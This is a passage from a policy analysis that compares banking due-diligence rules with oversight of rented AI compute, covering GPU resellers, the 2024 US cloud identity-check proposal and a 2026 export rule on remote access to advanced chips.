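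Banking rules fit colocation hosts worst. Heim and colleagues compared computing providers with banks, airlines and telephone companies, all of which governments use to check customers or keep records. Where the host and the operator are different companies, the comparison with a bank fits only the operator. A correspondent bank processes every payment that a respondent bank sends through it, so it can compare the activity with what the respondent told it to expect. A host doesn't process its tenants' computing work, so if a rule required it to assess a neocloud's customer checks, it would have only the paperwork and a power reading as evidence.

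### Resale as a payable-through account

Much GPU resale resembles a payable-through account, on which the respondent's customers can write cheques themselves. Suppose a reseller leases 2,000 bare-metal servers from a neocloud and lets 500 of them to an AI developer:

1. The developer signs a contract with the reseller and pays it.
2. The reseller gives the developer login credentials for the 500 servers.
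3. The developer logs in, installs its own software and starts its jobs.
4. The neocloud bills the reseller for the hours.

The reseller need not take part in the work after handing over the credentials. The developer operates the neocloud's machines directly, and the neocloud may not know the developer's name.

There is good reason to prefer the stricter banking rule, which requires a respondent bank to identify everyone with direct access and hand over their details on request. An ordinary respondent bank sees each instruction before passing it on, so it can refuse a suspicious one. A reseller that has given its customer the login cannot refuse individual instructions, and it usually can't see the power use or network traffic either. The neocloud can see a suspicious pattern and the reseller can name the customer, but a regulator needs to connect the pattern to the customer.

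US examiners expect somewhat more than the international standard. FFIEC's *Payable Through Accounts*, a chapter of the examiners' manual, says a bank should hold substantially the same information on the ultimate users as on its direct customers, or be able to get it "through a trusted third-party arrangement". The third-party option would suit resellers, who guard their customer lists from suppliers. An independent custodian could keep the list and release a name only when the lessor had a reason to ask.

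Some kinds of resale don't fit this model. If a company rents chips and sells answers from a model it runs itself, its customers never control the machines, and the company is the end user. If a reseller accepts training jobs and runs them through its own scheduler, it sees each request before the job runs, much as an ordinary respondent does. Even then, the US definition of a payable-through account, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Special Due Diligence for Correspondent Accounts and Private Banking Accounts* (2011), includes customers who bank through a subaccount, and a private share of a cluster looks rather like a subaccount. A workable test is whether the customer can run code of its choice on the upstream company's machines.

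A reseller might prefer a comparison with the omnibus account, which pools the business of an intermediary's clients under the intermediary's name. FinCEN (2006) said that a securities or futures firm generally need not check the foreign institutions behind such an account. A bulk lease of 2,000 servers resembles a pool, but clients of an omnibus account normally trade through the intermediary, whereas the developer works directly on the servers. The omnibus model therefore fits a reseller that runs jobs through a scheduler better than one that hands over logins.

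The payable-through rule also has no minimum size, and copying that would be a mistake. At the rate worked out earlier, a single H100 would need about 9,000 years to perform 10^26 operations. Compiling a full due-diligence file on a student who rents one for an afternoon would cost money and reveal nothing about large training runs.

Banks' early experience with these accounts shows that access can spread widely when nobody limits the layers of resale. In a letter that is no longer in force, the US deposit insurer described banks that collected signature cards in bulk from abroad and then processed thousands of cheques with little or no attempt to check the signatories (FDIC, 1995). Some foreign banks had begun selling access to other foreign banks, which signed up their own customers, so the number of people who could draw on one account rose from hundreds to thousands. FFIEC now tells banks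 to prohibit or restrict such tiers by contract. A lessor could do the same with resellers that supply other resellers.

### A compute job has no sender's name

Payment rules require banks to collect information on the sender and recipient and pass it along. This makes it available to the other institutions in the chain and to the police, as the financial-inclusion group CGAP explains. FATF (2025) tightened these rules. According to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow, the changes take effect by the end of 2030 and will require cross-border payments above $1,000 or €1,000 between individuals to include the sender's name, address and date of birth. FATF (2026) was still consulting on guidance for the changes in June 2026.

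Banks search payment messages for listed names. This practice has no equivalent for compute, because a training job consists of code and data, with no field for the name of the person behind it. A rule for compute would have to attach the identity to something the lessor already handles, most obviously the server reservation. Each time a reseller assigned servers to a customer, it could enter a reference number for that customer, which the lessor would store without learning the name.

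Every reseller would have to use the same ID number for the same customer, or the lessor could not add up what one customer rents through several resellers. Banks already use a worldwide code for companies, the legal entity identifier, and resellers could use it too. A customer could still hide its total by renting through several companies, so large users would also have to disclose their beneficial owners.

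### A training run builds up over weeks

US banks must report transactions above $10,000 in a day. Egan and Heim recount that customers responded by splitting their transactions across days and accounts. This practice is known as "structuring", and Congress made it a crime. Egan and Heim expected AI developers to try splitting training runs in the same way.

A daily limit would not work for compute, because a run is large only in total. Suppose a developer rents 9,500 H100s through each of four resellers for 90 days, and all four buy from the same neocloud. Each reseller supplies 855,000 chip-days, or about 2.5 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of the 10^26 threshold. No reseller can see the total, but the neocloud can if the four reservations show the same customer number. If the developer used four neoclouds, the neoclouds would have to share records to see the total, and Egan and Heim warn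 that US antitrust law may restrict this. They recommend that the government publish guidance on what competitors may share.

The total also needs a time limit. Voci proposed counting only computation within a short period, such as three months, because a customer who uses chips steadily for other purposes will eventually cross any threshold. For example, 5,000 H100s in constant use would pass 10^26 operations in less than two years. But a three-month window would miss a developer who trained one model on 19,000 chips for six months. A longer window, or a separate count for each project, would be harder to evade.

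One advantage of the slow pace is that a lessor can ask about a 90-day run in its first week and still have time to stop it. FATF notes that a correspondent bank normally asks about an unusual payment after it has gone through.

Egan and Heim acknowledge, however, that providers have difficulty verifying a customer's stated purpose, and that some sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to see the customer's data. Similarly, Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, expected cloud companies to rely on customers for details such as how they test their models for safety. The banking practice of comparing expected with actual activity still works for quantities. For example, a customer who declared a small research project and then reserved 10,000 linked chips would need to explain the difference.

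### Resellers without a supervisor

A correspondent bank has to judge how well the authorities supervise its respondent bank. In 1995, the FDIC recommended ending a payable-through arrangement if the US bank could not rely on the foreign bank's supervisor to make that bank identify its customers. Most compute resellers have no such supervisor, so a lessor that followed this advice literally would have to drop them.

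Voci thought the comparison with banking failed because international bodies have given finance common standards for verifying identity, whereas rented computing has none. Foreign providers generally do not check identities. History suggests, however, that national rules can come before international standards. According to Egan and Heim's dates, the main US law on bank reporting was in effect by 1972, 17 years before the G7 countries founded FATF.

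The same history suggests that rules need enforcement to work. According to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce the reporting duty until 1985, and few banks complied before a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston. Compliance is also expensive. They cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion complying with financial-crime rules in 2022.

Auditors could partly fill the gap. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency, accredit private auditors to review exporters' customer checks. They also suggest auditing how much computing capacity cloud providers supply to their customers, and they rate both methods as moderately effective. No accreditation system exists yet. Their proposed customer-check audits cover chip exporters, but an auditor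 could examine a reseller's files in much the same way.

An auditor who depends on a reseller for fees may be reluctant to find fault, and a determined company can deceive even an honest auditor. Avellar and Grunewald cite a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men showed inspectors dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers after the real ones had gone to China. A reseller's auditor could at least start from an independent figure, the lessor's bill. If the lessor billed 10 million chip-hours and the customer files accounted for 9 million, the reseller would have to show who used the remaining million or that the chips stood idle.

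The ban on shell banks fits rented compute fairly well. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a bank with a physical presence has a fixed address, at least one full-time employee, operating records on the premises and a licensing authority that can inspect it. A lessor can check a reseller for all of these except the licensing authority.

### Privacy

Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* argues that customer checks would not show the government what people do in the cloud, and are no more surveillance than the checks banks make. That is true of collecting names and addresses, but reports on what a customer is training go further, and the law may not allow them. Voci pointed to the Stored Communications Act, which stops US cloud companies from disclosing customer records without legal process, the customer's consent or a narrow exception. *Comprehensive AI governance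 requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) also lists conflict with privacy rules among the obstacles to cloud customer checks.

Consent could solve part of this problem, since a reseller's contract can require customers to let the lessor learn their names. Routine reports to a government would probably need a statute. Foreign customers add another difficulty because, as Allison and Triolo note, European governments already resent US legal access to data held abroad. Leaving the files with the reseller until someone has a reason to ask for them would reduce this conflict but not remove it.

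### Whether lessors would drop small resellers

Strict rules might make large lessors drop small resellers, as correspondent banks dropped many respondent banks. Nobody has data on this yet, but rough arithmetic suggests which resellers would be at risk. Suppose a lessor spends $100,000 a year on checking a reseller, charges $2 per chip-hour and keeps 10% as profit before the cost of the checks. It would then lose money on any reseller that spends less than $1 million a year, which is the price of renting 57 chips constantly. A reseller renting 5,000 chips would bring the lessor about $8.8 million in profit, almost 90 times the cost of the checks.

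On these assumptions, the cost of checks would drive out only resellers too small to host a large training run. Exempting those resellers from most of the duties would therefore weaken oversight only a little, provided the lessor could still add up one customer's use across several resellers. Voci opposed identity rules but asked that, if the government imposed them anyway, the duties vary with a provider's size and risk.

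Fear of penalties is harder to contain, because one bad customer of a small reseller could cost the lessor far more than it earns from that reseller. Lessors also compete with their resellers, so a lessor could use compliance as an excuse to drop a rival. Pressure from lessors can spread down the chain. FATF describes a "cascade" in which respondent banks close their riskiest customers' accounts to satisfy their own correspondent banks. A reseller might likewise turn away a foreign start-up to satisfy its lessor.

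The harm would probably be smaller than in banking, where a country can lose its access to dollars. But small buyers depend on resellers, much as small banks depend on nested accounts. Buyers that lost their supplier might also move to a less careful one.

Two measures from banking would help. A rule can state that a lessor need not investigate every customer of a reseller, as FATF did for correspondent banks, although Habib's penalty shows that regulators must then keep to it. The rule can also make cutting off a reseller a late step. FATF wants correspondents to explain their concerns to the respondent's senior managers, consider limiting the service and, in some cases, give notice before they end the relationship. A reseller would also have to pay for only one audit if every lessor accepted the same accredited one.

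### Rules to copy, adapt or drop

| Banking rule | Verdict | In rented compute |
|---|---|---|
| Check the respondent's identity, owners and business | Copy | The lessor checks each reseller |
| Assess the respondent's own controls | Copy | The lessor tests how the reseller identifies its users |
| Agree who is responsible for what | Copy | The resale contract covers requests for information, deadlines and further resale |
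| Try limits and notice before closing an account | Copy | The lessor suspends the suspect servers first, unless the danger is urgent |
| Identify direct users of payable-through accounts and supply their details on request | Adapt | Applies where a customer can run its own code, above a set number of chip-hours |
| Ask about nested banks | Adapt | Every reseller discloses any resellers it supplies, not only those in a high-risk category |
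| Refuse shell banks | Adapt | The lessor requires an address, staff and records |
| Compare expected with actual activity | Adapt | The lessor compares chip-hours, cluster size and network use with the declared purpose |
| Send names with each payment | Adapt | The reseller attaches a customer number to each server reservation |
| Report transactions above a daily limit | Adapt | The lessor keeps a running total for each end user across resellers |
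| Judge the respondent's supervisor | Drop for now | An accredited audit takes its place |
| Search payment messages for listed names | Drop | The lessor or reseller checks names when a customer signs up |
| Apply correspondent duties to companies that process nothing | Drop | The host identifies its tenant and keeps power records |

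## The 2024 US proposal to make cloud providers answer for resellers

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed applying several of these banking practices to rented computing. The proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and stop supplying any reseller that refused. It applied to infrastructure as a service (IaaS), meaning rented processing, storage or networking on which customers can run software of their choice.

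### Two executive orders, one of them revoked

President Trump issued Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. It targeted hackers who rent American servers, launch an attack and move to another provider before investigators can trace them. The order directed the Commerce Department to require IaaS providers to verify their foreign customers' identities, and allowed the department to restrict accounts linked to attacks.

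President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, added a reporting requirement for AI. Providers would have to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign person used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The order also extended the identity checks to foreign resellers, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024) explained.

Commerce took comments on the draft until 29 April 2024 and received nearly 500, according to *BSA's Commerce Comments Address Reducing Costs for IaaS Providers* (Friedman). On 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked Order 14110. Order 13984 remains in effect, and a White House notice of March 2026 extended the national emergency behind it for another year. Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule or formally withdrawn the draft, so as of December 2026 no provider has any duty under it.

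Order 13984 still provides a legal basis for identity checks by American providers and resellers, and for restrictions on named countries or persons. The provisions on foreign resellers and AI training came from Order 14110. Without them, an American lessor would have to identify a reseller in Singapore, because the reseller is a foreign customer, but nobody would have to identify the developer who rents from that reseller.

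Commerce could try to justify the reseller provisions under Order 13984, which calls for rules on verifying any foreign "lessee or sub-lessee". A reseller's customer is much like a sub-lessee, and the draft lists Order 13984 but not Order 14110 among its legal authorities. A court might still reject this argument, since Commerce attributed the provisions to Order 14110, which is now revoked. The training reports would be harder to justify this way, because Order 13984 predates them and concerns cyberattacks.

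### What counts as infrastructure as a service

The draft's definition covers any product that provides "processing, storage, networks, or other fundamental computing resources" and lets the customer run software that the provider has not chosen in advance. It includes free trials and unmanaged services, in which the provider only keeps the machine available, and it names bare-metal servers as an example of a covered product. A bare-metal lessor therefore could not have avoided the rule on the grounds that its customers control all the software.

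A company that rents chips and sells only answers from its own model would probably fall outside the definition, because its customers cannot install software. The definition sets no minimum company size. Commerce considered exempting small firms but decided that attackers could exploit even a small provider.

Colocation of a tenant's own machines also appears to fall outside the definition. Commerce explained that the definition covers services where the customer "does not manage or control the underlying hardware" and pays someone else for access to it. A colocation tenant controls its own hardware, and space, power and cooling are not computing resources. Commerce excluded domain-name registration on similar grounds. In one of its examples, an American company trains a model for a foreign client on machines in a third company's building. The company that does the training must report it,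 and Commerce mentions no duty for the building's owner.

This reading is uncertain because the draft says only that customers "typically" lack control of the hardware, and because many hosts sell network connections, which are on the list of computing resources. Some people also use "colocation" more broadly. In comments to another part of Commerce, the trade association INCOMPAS (2024) described colocation centres as places where companies rent equipment as well as space and bandwidth. A host that rents out servers would be an IaaS provider for those servers.

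The industry's silence on colocation is weak evidence for the narrower reading. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition, whose members include data centres, complained at length that the definition could cover blogs, private networks and photo storage, but never mentioned colocation.

The draft covers American companies and their foreign branches, but Commerce left out foreign subsidiaries after commenters argued that including them would exceed the president's order. Neither a Malaysian company nor an American provider's Malaysian subsidiary would have duties under the draft if it rented out its own chips in Malaysia.

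### Who would check whom

Every American provider would need a written customer identification programme. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would collect the customer's name, address, payment details, email address and telephone number. It would also record the IP addresses the customer used to access the account.

The same checks would apply to the customer's beneficial owners, defined as anyone with substantial control of the customer or at least 25% ownership. The US rule for foreign correspondent banks sets the ownership threshold at 10%. Providers could choose their own methods if these gave them a "reasonable belief" about each customer's identity. They would have to keep the records for two years after an account closed and certify the programme to Commerce every year. An account would be exempt once the provider had established that the customer and all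 its beneficial owners were American.

The proposal treated an American reseller as a provider, so the reseller would have to check its own customers and be accountable to the Commerce Department for the result. A company that only resold services could, by agreement, adopt its supplier's programme instead of writing its own, but it would still be responsible for the checks.

Unlike a correspondent bank, the supplier would not have to assess an American reseller's controls, presumably because Commerce can inspect and fine that reseller directly. According to Commerce's commentary, an American customer's account loses its exemption if the customer resells any of it to a foreign person. The text of the rule does not include this condition or require the customer to tell its supplier about the resale.

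Commerce has less power over a foreign reseller, so the draft worked through the American supplier. Suppose a US neocloud leases 2,000 servers to a reseller in Singapore, which rents 500 of them to a developer in Dubai:

1. The neocloud verifies the reseller as a foreign customer.
2. The neocloud makes sure that the reseller has a written identification programme that meets the American standard, and certifies it to Commerce every year. If Commerce asks for a copy, the neocloud has ten days to supply it.
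3. The reseller verifies the developer and keeps the records.
4. If the neocloud receives evidence that the reseller is neglecting its programme, or is not trying in good faith to prevent cyberattacks, it takes steps to close the account. Once it knows that the reseller has not fixed the problem, it must end the relationship within 30 days.

The draft's definition of knowledge includes deliberate ignorance, so a neocloud could not protect itself by declining to ask questions. If it kept supplying a reseller that broke the rules, the civil penalty could reach $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. On a $50 million lease, that could be $100 million. The US rule for correspondent banks lets a bank choose between limiting an account, filing a report and closing the account. But a lessor facing a fixed deadline and a penalty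 of that size would have good reason to drop a doubtful reseller early.

The draft is weakest where one foreign reseller supplies another. If the Singapore company sold to a second reseller, it would have to identify that reseller, but it is unclear whether anyone would have to identify the second reseller's customers. Commerce's commentary defines a foreign reseller as one with an account at an American provider, which excludes the second reseller. The rule's own definition omits this condition and might include the second reseller. Even then, the neocloud would have no contract with the second reseller, and the Singapore company's programme would not have to cover further resale.

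| Company | Position under the draft | Who identifies its customers | Order behind the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colocation host | Apparently outside | Nobody | None |
| American lessor or GPU-as-a-service seller | Provider | The company itself | 13984 |
| American reseller | Provider; may adopt its supplier's programme | The reseller | 13984 |
| Foreign reseller with an American supplier | Bound through its supplier | The reseller, under a programme its supplier must secure | 14110 (revoked) |
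| Second foreign reseller | Unclear | Unclear | 14110 (revoked) |
| Foreign company renting out its own chips abroad | Outside | Nobody | None |

### Reports on large training runs

An American provider would have 15 days to report any transaction that it knew could let a foreign person train a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. A foreign reseller would have 15 days to report such a transaction to its supplier, which would have to pass the report to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction.

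Each report would identify the customer and its owners, estimate the number of operations, and give the start and end dates and the type of chip. It would also describe how the customer protected the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and list any unauthorised access to them in the previous four years.

Commerce's examples interpret "transaction" broadly. A provider that invests in a foreign start-up and pays partly in computing credits must report if it has reason to believe the start-up will use the credits to train such a model. A company that agrees to train an ordinary model for a foreign client must also report if it learns partway through that the model will meet the conditions.

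Commerce planned to set those conditions later, in interpretive rules, rather than in the draft, and suggested that they might include a quantity of computation. The coalition objected that binding conditions require public comment first. It also wanted providers to be able to rely on customers' own declarations, arguing that providers cannot see what customers run.

The proposed rule exempted American developers, so it probably would not have produced a report on the Denton site, where the likely user is OpenAI. It also did not require anyone to add up a customer's use, so a foreign developer might have avoided a report by splitting its training run among several resellers.

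### Special measures against a country or person

The draft would also have let Commerce ban American providers from opening or keeping accounts for certain foreigners, or set conditions on those accounts. Commerce could have applied such a "special measure" to a country where a significant number of people offered or obtained American IaaS for cyberattacks, or to a foreign person with a pattern of doing so. The measures expressly covered resellers' accounts.

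This part of the draft is evidently modeled on section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act, the power FinCEN used against the Swiss bank MBaer. Section 311 applies to countries, institutions and types of account "of primary money laundering concern", and a heading in the draft refers to countries and persons "of primary malicious cyber-enabled activity concern". Both require officials to have reasonable grounds and to consider how much legitimate business the target does and whether the measure would put American companies at a competitive disadvantage.

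Section 311 has a wider range of measures, however, including milder ones that only require banks to keep records or collect information. The draft provided only for bans and conditions on accounts.

The Commerce Department was inconsistent about timing. Under its commentary, a measure would take effect 30 days after publication, but the proposed rule's text gives providers at least 180 days before they have to act, long enough for a developer to complete two 90-day training runs.

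Resale would also make a ban harder to enforce than one in banking, because a lessor that supplies a reseller may have no record of the end user's name. This part of the draft is based on Executive Order 13984, so Commerce could still adopt it.

### Whether resellers would have to reveal their customers

The coalition objected that resellers would have to give their customer lists to their suppliers, because the owner of the machines may never have the end user's details.

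The draft's definitions mostly resolve this objection. A "customer" is whoever contracts with a provider for an account, so the reseller is the lessor's customer and the end user is the reseller's. The lessor would need a foreign reseller's written programme and some totals, such as the number of customers, but not the customers' names.

Training reports are the exception, because a foreign reseller's report would reach Commerce through its supplier and would include the customer's name, owners and payment details. A customer planning a large training run is one the supplier would like to win for itself. Commerce could have avoided this problem by letting resellers file directly with it.

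The coalition also called for "more finely tuned divisions of responsibility" along the chain, which was a stronger argument. The draft gave American lessors no role in overseeing American resellers, even though a lessor's chip-hour records are the best check on whether a reseller's customer files are complete.

Some of the coalition's proposals would have badly weakened the checks. It asked for safe harbours, meaning practices that would automatically count as compliance. For products sold to larger businesses, a provider could treat a customer as American if the customer signed up from a US internet address, had a US billing address or declared itself American. A foreign developer could easily meet at least one of these conditions. The coalition's proposed exemption for mass-market products would have done less harm, because nobody buys 20,000 linked chips as a mass-market product.

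### How many firms, and at what cost

Commerce estimated that the proposal would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. It reached the lower figure by counting a core group of providers and assuming that no American resellers supply their products. The upper figure adds all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the 2020 census data, although Commerce thought most of them would not be affected.

The coalition argued that a better match was the census category for computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting, which has more than 17,000 members. Neither category isolates companies that resell AI chips. Commerce could not estimate the number of foreign resellers because providers keep that information private.

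Commerce allowed 20 minutes of a manager's time for each identity check. At $118 an hour, including benefits and overheads, that comes to $39. The coalition answered with a 2022 survey of global banks by Fenergo, a company that sells compliance software to banks, in which one customer review cost $500 to $4,500 and took 31 to 210 days. On Commerce's upper estimate of 1,837 firms with 1,000 new accounts each, the difference is enormous:

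1,837,000 checks × $39 ≈ $72 million a year

1,837,000 checks × $500 to $4,500 ≈ $0.9 billion to $8.3 billion a year

Bank reviews are a poor guide to the average cloud account. A bank reviewing a corporate client usually also checks where the client's money comes from and what payments to expect, which the draft did not require. Most of the days a bank review takes must be spent waiting, since $4,500 buys only 38 hours of work at Commerce's rate. Software can probably check an individual who pays by card in well under 20 minutes.

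The comparison is fairer for a company whose foreign owners hold it through several other companies, since 20 minutes looks too short for that check. But the cost hardly matters if such a customer wants a large cluster. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, renting 5,000 chips for 90 days costs $21.6 million, and a $4,500 review would add about 0.02%. A foreign student who rents one chip for four hours pays $8, so even Commerce's estimate of $39 per check is almost five times the price of the rental. The draft's lack of a minimum rental size is a bigger flaw than any error in the cost per check.

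The coalition's figures for setting up a programme cast more doubt on Commerce's estimate. Commerce allowed 80 hours of a manager's time, or $9,440, and included no software engineering. One coalition member estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and could spend more than $1 million. This is one estimate from an interested party, but a provider that now collects only an email address and a card number would have to rebuild its sign-up process.

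### Support and opposition

Much of the recorded support came before AI was part of the plan. Commerce received 21 comments on an early notice in 2021. It reported that commenters generally favoured verifying all prospective customers, although most also worried about the cost. Some opposed any exemptions. According to the coalition, the Motion Picture Association wanted a definition broad enough to cover domain registration, online advertising and payment processors. These supporters seem to have cared more about tracing the people behind websites than about overseeing large computing clusters.

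The US Chamber of Commerce accepted the aim of making American infrastructure harder for foreign attackers to use, but opposed the method (Voci, 2024). CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and communications companies, doubted that Congress had given the Commerce Department the power to make the rule, and the coalition had a similar doubt. The emergency-powers law behind the draft covers transactions with a foreign interest, but to find its foreign customers, a provider would have to question its American ones too.

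Amazon's cloud business argued that the rule could defeat its own purpose by "potentially driving customers to foreign cloud infrastructure providers" (Friedman, 2024, *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*). Amazon had an obvious interest in making this argument, but customers would have had a real incentive to switch, since the rule did not cover foreign companies renting out their own chips abroad. Microsoft wanted to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" and concentrate on the most useful information (Friedman, 2024, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*).

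The draft let a provider apply for an exemption from identity checks if it ran a programme to detect and stop abuse of its services. Commerce would consider how well the provider oversaw its resellers. The Institute for Security and Technology, which published *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation*, was studying how providers might run such programmes jointly. The coalition liked the idea of an exemption but found the conditions so vague that applying might cost more than doing the checks.

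An exempt provider would still have had to report large training runs. This requirement made sense because abuse detection looks for signs of an attack, such as stolen credentials or suspicious account activity, and a foreign developer training a large model under its own name might show none of them.

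## The 2026 US export rules on remote access to chips

For nearly eighteen years, the US government did not treat renting out computing power as an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in a January 2009 advisory opinion that its rules did not cover computing capacity supplied through a cloud, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The bureau also took the view that a foreigner who used a program on an American server without downloading any code had not received an export. A Chinese company that needed a licence to buy an Nvidia H100 could therefore rent the same chip in Malaysia without one.

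The Bureau of Industry and Security changed this for large customers on 19 November 2026, when its interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect. The rule adds § 744.24 to the Export Administration Regulations, which govern US exports of commercial technology. Because the rule is interim final, it binds companies before the public has commented on it. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Commerce cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as its authority for skipping the usual notice and comment. The 2024 proposal on cloud identity checks went through a full comment period and never took effect.

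The new rule licenses the chips rather than the rental. A company needs a licence if it ships or transfers advanced chips knowing that a data centre will use them to supply a Chinese company with a large amount of computing power. The rule leaves the 2009 opinion in place but, in Wiley's view, makes it much narrower.

### When a company needs a licence

The requirement applies when four conditions hold together:

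1. A company exports advanced AI chips or servers from the United States, reexports them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country.
2. It has "knowledge" that the chips are for a data centre that will provide direct or indirect access to computing power.
3. The access goes to a company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in Macau or a "Country Group D:5" country. That group consists of more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Iran and North Korea.
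4. The computing power exceeds 12,000,000 in aggregate total processing performance (TPP).

The location of the data centre makes no difference, as long as the chips have left the United States. The rule covers a data centre in Malaysia or Norway if it serves companies based in embargoed countries, although Johnson's early news report described the rule as a limit on data centres in the embargoed countries themselves. A Chinese developer can't avoid the rule by renting through a Singapore subsidiary, because the location of the parent's headquarters counts.

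The export regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability as well as certainty. Like the definition in the 2024 draft, this one also covers deliberate ignorance. A lessor that asked sensible questions and received convincing forgeries probably did not have knowledge.

In the preamble explaining the rule, the bureau says that data centres, foreign chip foundries and chip exporters must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed countries. Ownership and headquarters are separate tests. If a Chinese investor holds 30% of a Singapore start-up, the lessor's checks should find the stake, but the lessor does not need to treat the start-up as Chinese unless its ultimate parent is headquartered in China.

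The words "direct or indirect" extend the rule to resale. If a lessor supplies a reseller in Dubai and the reseller supplies a Chinese developer, the data centre gives the developer indirect access. A lessor therefore cannot comply with the rule by confirming only that its own customer is from Dubai.

### The threshold in chips

TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,978 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,978 × 8 = 15,824. The threshold then works out as:

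12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

A customer with 758 H100s is just under the limit, and one more chip would put it over. Newer chips are faster, according to their makers' published speeds, so a customer needs fewer of them to reach the limit.

| Chip | Trillion 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Chips within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,978 | 15,824 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 20,920 | 573 |
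| Nvidia B200, in an eight-chip server | 4,500 | 36,000 | 333 |
| Nvidia GB200, in a 72-chip rack | 5,000 | 40,000 | 300 |

Four full GB200 racks hold 288 chips with a combined TPP of 11.52 million, and a fifth rack crosses the line.

This is a low threshold for a rule aimed at advanced models. On the assumptions used earlier for H100s, 758 of them would perform about 2 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, a fiftieth of the 10^26 set in the revoked 2023 executive order. They would need about 12 years to reach that total. By Epoch AI's estimate, the Denton site has more than 330 times the threshold. But renting 758 chips at $2 an hour each costs about $13 million a year, so a lessor should easily notice a customer of this size. A colocation host probably would not, because the chips draw only about one megawatt.

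The threshold also measures computing speed, with no obvious allowance for time. A customer who rents 1,000 H100s for a weekend appears to exceed it, while one who rents 700 for five years does not, despite performing more than 600 times as much computation. A limit on speed is easier to apply than one on total computation, because the lessor can check speed against the order before work starts, whereas the total depends on how long the customer stays.

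It is less clear which customers' chips a data centre has to add together. The preamble refers in one place to access for "an entity" and in others to "companies". Suppose a neocloud has 20 unrelated Chinese customers using 50 H100s each. None comes near the limit alone, but together they use 1,000 chips. A cautious operator would count them together until the bureau says otherwise.

The limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A lessor that rents a Chinese developer 300 H100s at each of three sites crosses the threshold if the sites are linked, because all 900 chips are then counted together, but not if they are unlinked. The law firm suggests that operators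 with several sites consider separating the machines that serve customers based in the listed countries from those that serve everyone else. A developer that splits its order among unconnected suppliers would avoid having its chips counted together.

Counting by data centre creates a different problem when lessors share a building. Two neoclouds in the same colocation hall might each rent out 500 H100s to Chinese companies. If the hall counts as one data centre, it is over the limit, but neither neocloud can see the other's customers. The host has contracts with both neoclouds but doesn't know who their customers are. The bureau could avoid this by treating each operator's installation as a separate data centre, but an operator could then divide its chips among affiliated companies to stay under the limit.

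### Changes after the chips arrive

Export licences usually depend on what the exporter knows when it ships the goods. Section 744.24 also applies to later changes of use. The export regulations define a transfer within a country as a change in an item's end use or end user, so a transfer can happen without anyone moving a server.

A lessor in Malaysia that imported 4,000 H100s to serve local banks would need a licence for the change if it later rented 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer. A company that bought the chips second-hand would need one too, because, according to Morrison Foerster, the requirement applies whether or not the company holding the chips took part in the original export.

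The rule also covers foreign-made equipment that contains covered US chips, such as a server assembled in Taiwan, if the company knows of the prohibited use. US export rules often exempt foreign-made goods that contain only a small share of controlled American parts, but a company with that knowledge cannot use the exemption here.

A check at sign-up is therefore not enough. A Chinese customer might start with 500 H100s and expand to 800, or a Chinese company might buy a Singaporean customer that already rents 1,000. The lessor would see the expansion in its own order book but would have to learn about the acquisition from the customer or the news.

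### Who has to apply

For a new shipment, the applicant is the company that exports, reexports or transfers the chips. It is harder to tell who is responsible for later changes, for which the Bureau of Industry and Security puts the duty on "the owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer".

That phrase is ambiguous. "Owner" might mean the owner of the chips or of the building. The final words suggest that the owner and operator are examples of parties that make a transfer, in which case a company that transfers nothing does not need to apply.

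In a hypothetical chain of four companies, a landlord in Malaysia provides a data hall to a Singaporean lessor, which owns and operates 4,000 H100s there. A reseller in Dubai rents 1,000 of them from the lessor and sublets them to the Thai subsidiary of a Chinese developer. The arrangement needs a licence because the end user's parent is Chinese and the 1,000 chips have a combined TPP of 15.8 million.

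The landlord probably does not have to obtain the licence. It neither owns the chips nor decides who uses them, and if "owner" included it, a company that may not know what its tenant sells would have to apply for a licence. But General Prohibition Ten, another part of the export regulations, forbids anyone to store or service an item while knowing that someone has violated the rules in connection with it. A landlord that learned of the unlicensed rental and kept supplying power could violate that provision. A high electricity reading alone would not give it that knowledge.

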